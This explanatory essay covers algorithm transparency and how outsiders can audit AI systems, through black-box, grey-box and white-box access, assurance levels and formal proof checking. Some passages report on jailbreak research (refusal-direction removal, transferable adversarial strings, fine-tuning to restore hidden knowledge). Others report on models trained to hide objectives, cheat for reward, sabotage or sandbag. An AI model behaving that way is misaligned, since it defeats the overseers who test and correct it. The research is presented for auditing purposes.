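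X published the code for a rewritten system in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk promised to publish again every four weeks. The January release left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", as well as the trained model and its data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases give only a pretence of transparency. In May, X (2026) added a small two-layer trained model that outsiders could run. X also said in its notes that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. If so, the code now explains less of the ranking than it did in 2023, because more of the decision happens inside the model.

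The 13 August release included the ranking weights again. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, described this release as far more informative than the earlier ones and noted that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. The weight for a reply had dropped from 13.5 to 5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Thickstun's criticism therefore fits the January release better than the August one.

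None of this shows that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to confirm that it does, but IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reported on 25 July that X had named no auditors and described no process. Even if X is honest, the published code can become outdated. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied has had only two substantial updates since its first release.

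### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish descriptions of their algorithms instead of code. An entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes how the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to choose which new care providers to look at first. It also records that the system is in use and that the inspectorate has assessed its effect on privacy. A care provider could not calculate its own priority from the entry, but it would know that the algorithm exists and whom to ask. In Britain, central government departments publish similar records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

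The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. The number of missing algorithms is harder to determine. In a 2025 letter, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its enterprise agency had identified 38 algorithms and published nine of them, in addition to four already in the register. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, the tax authority had dealt with 39 of the 84 algorithms it classed as having a significant impact. Amsterdam has 69 entries in the register. Aalsmeer, a small town nearby, has none because it has not joined, so its residents cannot tell from the register whether the town uses no algorithms or has not reported them.

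These registers tell people that an algorithm exists, which they need to know before they can contest or audit it. A paragraph in plain language is probably more useful for this than 615,000 lines of code, although it does not let anyone check a calculation.

### Proving something about a secret rule

Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to prove that they apply one fixed rule to everybody, even when they have a good reason to keep the rule secret. The simplest tool for this is a cryptographic commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. One way to make one is with a hash function, which quickly turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that produce the same string.

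A council with a secret rule could use a commitment as follows:

1. It writes the rule in a file and adds a long random number. Without the number, people could guess likely rules, hash them and look for a match.
2. It publishes the hash of the file before applications open.
3. If someone later challenges a decision, it gives the file to a judge, who hashes it and compares the result with the published string.

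A matching file proves that the council fixed this rule before it knew who would apply. If the council cannot produce one, the judge can draw an adverse inference. But until the rule is revealed, applicants have no evidence that the council followed it.

A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues describe, the council makes separate commitments to its rule, an applicant's data and the decision, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the decision.

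Suppose, in a simplified example with one applicant, that the whole rule is a secret income limit of £1,500 a month and all incomes are multiples of £100. The council picks a secret random string and hashes it 15 times, once for each £100 of the limit, each time hashing the previous result. It publishes the fifteenth result, which would be the same for every applicant.

An applicant earns £1,400. The council approves the application and sends the applicant the result of the first hash. The applicant hashes it 14 times, once for each £100 of income, and arrives at the published string. This proves that the limit is at least £1,400. The applicant cannot tell whether it is £1,500 or £5,000, because the string the council sent would look equally random in either case.

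Suppose an official wants to approve a friend who earns £1,600. The friend has to reach the published string after 16 hashes, but the council's chain is only 15 long. The official would need to find something that hashes to the secret starting string, which nobody can do. The scheme protects only against favours. The council could still refuse a qualified applicant by sending nothing, so a complete system must also prove that each refusal was correct.

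General-purpose proofs can handle almost any calculation, including a trained model's. Roughly, the prover breaks the calculation into simple equations, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. *Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes building such proofs into how companies develop and run models, so that the companies can demonstrate compliance without exposing the model or its data.

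The main practical obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, whereas the run itself takes a modern chip about a second. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. At these speeds, a company could prove a contested decision or a random sample of answers, but not every reply from a busy chatbot.

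A zero-knowledge proof could have assured Loomis that COMPAS used the same secret formula for him as for everyone else, but it would not have shown whether the formula was fair or how much his arrests counted. Such proofs can also establish more than consistency. For example, a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same with a different recorded gender. But someone has to think of that question first, and a model that ignores gender may still rely on facts correlated with it, such as part-time work. People who demand publication often hope that readers will notice problems nobody thought to ask about, and a zero-knowledge proof cannot help with that.

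### When everyone has the weights

An open-weight release includes the trained model itself, which Twitter's 2023 release lacked. Outsiders can test the model on any input, record every intermediate number and repeat the calculation. People who run their own copy also know which version they are using, although a company that offers the model as a service may have changed it.

Even so, nobody can generally say why such a model answers as it does. If an open-weight model advises a bank to refuse a loan, an engineer can list every step of the calculation and still have no reason to give the applicant. Bekavac and Mayer add that even with Grok's weights and prompts, an auditor who reran the model on a post might get a different label from the one X used. (X generates each label once and stores it, so handing over the stored labels would solve much of this.)

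Researchers have nonetheless learned things from open weights that they could not have learned from code or outputs alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They recorded the models' internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests and calculated the average difference between the two. When they removed this one pattern from a model's calculations, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. These interventions confirmed an explanation of part of the refusal mechanism, but it does not cover why a model classes a particular request as harmful. The finding also gives anyone who downloads such a model a cheap way to disable its refusals.

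Findings from open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to calculate near-gibberish strings that made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

Researchers can learn more when a developer also releases the training data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published 16 models along with their data and 154 saved versions of each from different points in training. This let them test whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage it sees late in training, which nobody could have done with the final weights alone. The timing made little difference, so a developer could not expect to protect sensitive text by placing it early.

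## What auditors can conclude from different kinds of access

The developers of the most capable models keep the weights and training data private, so an outside auditor can examine only what the developer agrees to show. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only outputs can support only much weaker conclusions than auditors with more access, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. The paper places grey-box access, in which the auditor sees outputs and some internal information, between black-box and white-box access. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, data and anything else about how the developer built and uses the system.

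### Outputs only

Black-box access is enough to prove that a system can fail. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, the transcript proves the failure, whatever the weights contain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the evidence comes from the actual system and the same test works regardless of the system's internals. Black-box access also lets the auditor choose the inputs. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's fraud model on invented people had the model itself, but black-box access would have been enough for that experiment.

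What an auditor can conclude depends a lot on which version of the system they can query. Suppose the public version of a chatbot won't explain how to attack a power station's controls. The model may lack the ability, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of black-box access that help distinguish these cases, including a version of the model without safety training, a switch that turns the filters off, and the model's written reasoning. If the version without safety training also fails to give a useful answer, the auditor has some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

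A clean set of results is harder to interpret than a failure. Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of every other use. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run, and at some value of p a clean run has only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

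An auditor who has run n tests and seen no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of n tests would produce no failures.

After 3,000 clean tests, that limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that means up to 10,000 failures a day. The auditor can't tell from these tests whether the true number is zero or several thousand. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million clean tests, as many as three days of ordinary use. Judging the answers at a minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

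Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure could do. A shop could accept a chatbot that gets its opening hours wrong once in a thousand conversations, but nobody should accept one that gives working instructions for making a nerve agent that often. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

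### Whether the tests resemble real use

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions can easily fail. An auditor might write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the 3,000 tests provide little more information than 30 would, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

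Auditors also have to write their tests before they know what users will ask. A person who wants to misuse the system will keep rephrasing a request until something works, so a random sample of ordinary questions does not represent what that person will try. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a developer adds a tool or loosens a filter after the audit, so the results no longer apply to the system people use.

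In *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study from the non-profit lab Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models answer somewhat differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but they are another reason not to assume that an auditor's results match what ordinary users get.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Krywko quotes two people who disagree about auditing models by sampling real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and wants auditors to sample the model in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Chiodo is probably right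 about systems already in use, because their past conversations are a better guide to their past failures than any invented test. But an unreleased model has no such conversations, and an audit could prevent the most harm before release.

### Outputs with internal signals

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program running it usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. With black-box access, an auditor sees only the chosen word. Grey-box access can include the probabilities, which makes rare failures much easier to measure. If a question has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a particular dangerous answer, an auditor with black-box access would have to ask it about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate the answer's chance by running the question and answer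 through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's words.

Jones and colleagues used this to forecast failures. They generated requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and calculated how likely each request was to get a harmful answer. Most of the risk came from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and the highest probability grew in a regular way as the number of requests increased.

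Invented numbers can illustrate the pattern. The worst of 100 requests has a 1-in-10^8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10^4 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, while the number of requests has grown tenfold. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the chance will be 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. An auditor who could see only outputs would almost certainly have got 1,000 safe answers and found nothing to report.

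More formally, let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches. The method plots log(−log Q(n)) against log n, fits a straight line through the ten highest probabilities in the test set, and extends the line to the number of requests expected after release. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a line through ten points is sensitive to which requests are in the test set. The method also addresses only the problem of scale. It assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the later ones, and that nobody adapts their requests to what has worked before.

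Auditors with deeper access can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge may remain, and a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If a model still can't help with a dangerous task after the auditor has trained it to try, its earlier failures were probably not just refusals. This test matters most for models that users can fine-tune themselves, or whose weights someone might steal.

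Researchers classify these kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box, since a developer can offer it as an online service without handing over the weights. Brundage and colleagues call an audit black-box even if the auditor sees the model's scores for each word. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, because "black-box" could mean access to anything from the public website to a private version with every filter removed.

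Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate over some kinds of access. An outsider who analyses enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and design that the developer considers a trade secret. A list of the fine-tuning examples that defeated a model's safety training would also help people who want to misuse the model.

### Full weights

With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would change the output. A program can then use those calculations to search for inputs that cause a failure, instead of guessing. Zou and colleagues did this on open models to find the near-gibberish strings that also worked on ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on closed models were developed on open ones. An auditor with the closed model's own weights could search it directly, and would find failures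 that a person typing ordinary sentences would probably never discover.

The auditor can also change the model's internal numbers while it is running. If the model still behaves well when an auditor pushes those numbers towards a state associated with harmful answers, that is stronger evidence of safety than a list of sentences that failed to push it there. But researchers have mostly shown this for models that classify images, and Casper and colleagues describe the techniques as an active area of research.

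Weights may even provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is very hard to get from outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which this doesn't happen, but a white-box auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. The classifier will seldom do that badly on a capable model, though, because a person's politics help predict what they will write next, so the model is likely to represent them somewhere. The auditor also can't tell from a successful classifier whether the model uses what it represents, or rule out that a better classifier would succeed where this one failed.

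Auditors can work with a model's weights without taking a copy, which addresses the usual objection to white-box audits, that the weights might leak. Casper and colleagues suggest remote tools that run an auditor's analysis on the developer's computers, or secure rooms at the developer's offices. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in person.

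Special hardware can also help developers and auditors keep their secrets from each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an outside test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a machine that encrypts data in memory while using it. The organisers wanted evaluators to test the model without getting its weights, and without revealing their private test questions to Google, since a developer could train on them. Hardware encryption alone did not guarantee this, so the organisers needed further safeguards. The test is good evidence that outsiders can run a confidential black-box test, but it measured only the outputs of a small, cheap model on a single chip. Inspecting the internals of a much larger model under the same protection would be considerably harder.

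### Documents, training records and staff

An auditor who can read the developer's internal documents may learn important facts that cannot be learned from the model's weights, such as whether the developer ran a safety test five times and reported the best result, or whether managers ignored a concern that an employee raised. Casper and colleagues add that documents improve the auditor's other tests. For example, an auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country can look for biases they may have passed on. An auditor who has seen the developer's own test results can also spend their time on what the developer did not test.

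Training records can reveal a problem that tests of the finished model miss. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that had learned to seek reward during training, including by cheating on its tasks. Standard automated audits of its behaviour scored it about the same as the version from before that training. Researchers also ran Anthropic's routine training monitors over the records. Of the training tasks in which the model had cheated at least 1% of the time, the monitors flagged 97% as significant or severe. These records were unusually easy to read because the model's written reasoning openly described its cheating.

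Auditors can learn more from a developer's internal test results when they see more of them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer only makes a statement about the results. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which reassures only someone who already trusts OpenAI. At the middle level, the developer also explains its methods and sample sizes. At the highest, it shares the full reports and transcripts, so the auditor can check whether a poor score came from a weak model or a weak test.

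Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is like giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can say in five minutes which of forty dashboards anyone looks at, or why a test disappeared from the release checklist. METR has worked with internal evidence of this kind at Anthropic, but most evaluators have had far less.

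Auditors have also often had very little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. An auditor who has the full weights for five days may learn less than one who has black-box access for two months.

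### Blind experiments with hidden behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so it is hard to know how well these methods work. To test them, researchers can train a fault into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would score highly, whether or not users would want it, and then trained it not to reveal this aim.

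Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams studied the model's internal numbers, tested it with unusual prompts, and searched the training data for suspicious material.

This is the best-known evidence that deeper access helps, but four teams are a small sample. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic repeated the exercise in July 2025 with AI agents instead of human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Tools for studying the model's internals and for searching the training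 data were both key to success. In one run, the tools for studying internals suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

A larger experiment produced less favourable results for white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, then had an AI auditor investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. The auditor could make ten guesses per attempt.

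| What the auditor could use | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that started many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushed the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

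The three best tools were all black-box. The white-box tools helped with some models, especially those trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, but on average they slightly worsened results on the models most strongly trained not to confess. The "honesty" tool did harm because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor then followed these false leads.

One of the hidden behaviours was a bias against regulating AI. In one version of the model with this bias, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a white-box tool that breaks the model's internal numbers down into recognisable features. With two of the black-box tools, the auditor found it in 15 of 16. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the same white-box tool gave the auditor the right clue, features about the format of programming problems, but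 the auditor failed to work out what it meant.

These results show that access to a model's internals is of little use until someone has tools that turn them into usable evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the white-box output several times before the auditor could use it. But the results don't show that auditors can do without weights. The AI auditor was a fairly small model, and it had no training data to search. The successful black-box tools also needed control over the raw text that goes into the model, which ordinary chat products do not offer.

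Auditors seem to learn much more from a model's outputs when the model does not hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. The researcher read transcripts, with the help of automated tests, and sorted all five correctly within two hours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer clinical questions and had biases planted in them. Black-box audits succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Deeper access is therefore most valuable for models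 whose outputs reveal the least about them, but an auditor cannot know in advance which models those are.

### Four levels of assurance

An accurate audit of a model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company that built it. For example, the public version of a chatbot may be well protected while employees use a stronger version with no filters, or while the weights are stored on a poorly secured server. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and they designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show which of these errors an audit has ruled out. The levels grade the whole audit, including its length, the auditor's independence and the auditor's access to the model.

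| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs and word scores from several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents and that it has no undisclosed systems |
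| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use; staff from several departments | That the parts not sampled resemble the parts that were, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of every model; all training data; any employee, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring and the hardware work as they should, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
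| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws, and that nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

What an auditor can conclude depends on their level of access. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion covers one system and one set of tests, so the 3/n limit and all its assumptions apply. A level 2 auditor could say that they had repeated some of the company's own tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A level 3 auditor could say that the company had carried out no secret training run above a certain size. A level 4 auditor could add that they would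 have detected such a run even if the company had tried hard to hide it.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice, and only a few recent assessments had reached it. Most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. When developers did grant private access, it was usually under individual contracts that gave them a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor could publish. In some other industries, even level 1 assessments would not count as audits, because the assessor depends so much on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless proposed level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 mostly needed agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets, which they expected to be ready by the middle of 2026. Krywko reported in September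 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Levels 3 and 4 need technology that does not yet exist in a usable form. To rule out secret training runs, an auditor has to account for the company's computing power. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours, and the company's records account for 68 million. The other 4 million might be idle time and repairs, or the company might have used them to train an undisclosed model. Even complete records prove little if the company can edit them. Level 3 therefore requires cryptographic evidence that a given training run happened as the company describes, and a much better understanding of what goes on inside models. Someone other than the company must also pay the auditor, and an oversight body must be able to inspect the audit itself.

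At level 4, auditors assume that the company, or a government behind it, is determined to cheat and has the resources to do it well. They would have to check that the chips' reports are accurate, partly by taking some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would repeat one another's work. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and intend it for uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

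Real audits may not fit neatly into one level. An auditor could have the full weights of one model for a week and never speak to an employee, which would be level 3 access to the model and less than level 1 access to the company. An average grade would hide that difference, which is the most useful information about the audit.

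## Whether a checker must understand what it checks

Even an auditor with access to every weight, document and employee may be unable to say why a model gives the answers it does. Sceptics draw a broader conclusion from this:

1. To audit a decision, an auditor must follow the reasoning behind it.
2. Nobody can follow the reasoning of a system far above human ability.
3. So no human authority can audit such a system's decisions.

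Publishing the system would not help its checkers understand it. Jenna Burrell explained part of the reason in *How the machine thinks* (2016), a paper on systems such as spam filters and credit scores. Burrell gave three reasons an algorithm can be opaque: its owners keep it secret, the people looking at it lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning has made it too large and strange for even an expert to follow. Publication ends the secrecy and hiring experts supplies the skill, but a learned system stays opaque after both. A system far above human ability also creates a capability gap. Its checkers might not understand its reasons even if someone could extract them from the weights.

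Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), criticised the assumption that anyone who can see a system can know how it works and govern it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. A sceptic can accept both points. But people can often check a decision without knowing how a system reached it, and the sceptical argument assumes they can't.

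### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051. One method is to divide 8051 by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, all leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone can check this answer in seconds by calculating 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051.

A cleverer person might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). That gives 83 and 97 without a search. The checker doesn't need to know which method the finder used, or be able to think of either. With larger numbers, finding becomes far harder than checking. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time.

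Some answers are much harder to check. The next odd number, 8053, is prime, so there are no factors to show anyone. The obvious way to check is to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as finding out in the first place. A claim that a model has a dangerous flaw is like the claim about 8051, because one transcript can prove it. A claim that the model has no such flaw is more like the claim about 8053. (Mathematicians have found short certificates that a number is prime. Nobody has found one for a safe model.)

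In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was hard to find but easy to check. The AI model Claude Fable had helped to find it. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It holds that such a map is reversible as a whole if it passes a test of being reversible near every point, which is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. Alpöge's map passes the test but sends three different points to the same place. The output alone is not enough to tell which of the three it came from, so the map is not reversible as a whole.

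Part of the check is school arithmetic. The map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and its third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0, and at (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other two outputs match as well, so the map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The determinant takes longer to calculate by hand, but it is −2 everywhere.

The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published a computer-checked verification, dated the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

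Explaining the map has taken longer. Tao worked out most of the geometry behind it, but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for one crucial step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the map but not the numbers in front of them. Mathematicians knew that the answer was right before they understood why it worked.

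### Letting a computer follow the proof

Few results are that easy to check. Checking most theorems means following a long argument, but a computer can do this. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a comparatively small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles are defined. It asks whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude's operator maps no such part into itself. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself,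 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. Two papers from 2023 had argued the opposite, but because the proof was checked formally, nobody has to judge which side's reasoning sounds more convincing.

The outsiders also had to confirm that the theorem Claude had proved was the one people cared about. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that such operators exist in Banach spaces, a broader class. If the formal statement had said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", the checkers would have accepted a correct proof of an old result. The outsiders also deleted the word "closed", which makes the theorem false, and found that the proof then failed. These checks require a good understanding of what the theorem states, but little understanding of its proof.

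Some formal proofs are too long for anyone to read. According to Anthropic, Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take five months.

People who rely on such a proof also have to trust the checking program. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and Go Check Yourself used a later version. Two of its three checkers were also independent of Lean's own, which makes it less likely that a single bug caused all three to accept a bogus proof.

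### Weaknesses that only officials have checked

Anthropic published both mathematical results in full, so anyone could check them. The public saw almost none of the evidence in another case. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government but, unlike with the attack on HAWK, they did not publicly name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

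Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the finding. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

An official body can therefore vouch for an unpublished result that an AI system helped to produce. Experts can sometimes check an attack by running it, as with HAWK, but otherwise they have to follow the argument. It is not public whether British experts did either or relied on the NSA's assessment.

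Outsiders can't tell how worried to be. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA said the discoveries posed a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Both can be true, since a weakness can be serious and still very hard to exploit, but the statements don't much help a hospital decide how quickly to replace its systems. NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but did not name any broken algorithm.

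In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026) describes the guesswork that followed. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that both of the main systems behind web encryption were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed and expensive upgrades, and wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them talk. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, since an agency that breaks codes might have had reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders have little reason to take the NSA's word about an attack, even though nobody doubts that it is competent to check one.

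Google researchers had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that in March 2026 they compromised by publishing a zero-knowledge proof instead of the design, so anyone could verify the claim without learning the method. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, writes that publishing only the proof would let defenders plan without helping attackers, though the team did not expect the secret to last the year.

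Google's proof software had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm exploited them to produce a proof that appeared to beat Google's result on every measure, without making a quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. Even so, this method gives the public much better evidence than an official's assurance, because outsiders could find out what was wrong with it.

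### Claims that have no exact statement

A proof checker needs an exact statement, and "this model is safe to release" isn't exact because it doesn't specify which users, which tools or how much harm. An auditor could choose an exact statement such as "the model never prints this recipe word for word", but a paraphrase of the recipe would be just as dangerous.

It is more useful to ask how someone could check each claim that a decision depends on.

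| How to check | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| By proof or calculation | This payment program never pays the same invoice twice | An exact statement and a trustworthy checking program |
| By experiment | Beginners who use this model do no better at a dangerous laboratory task than beginners with a search engine | A fair comparison and a measure chosen in advance |
| Only by waiting | People who confide in this chatbot for five years will not become lonelier | Good records, time, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise |
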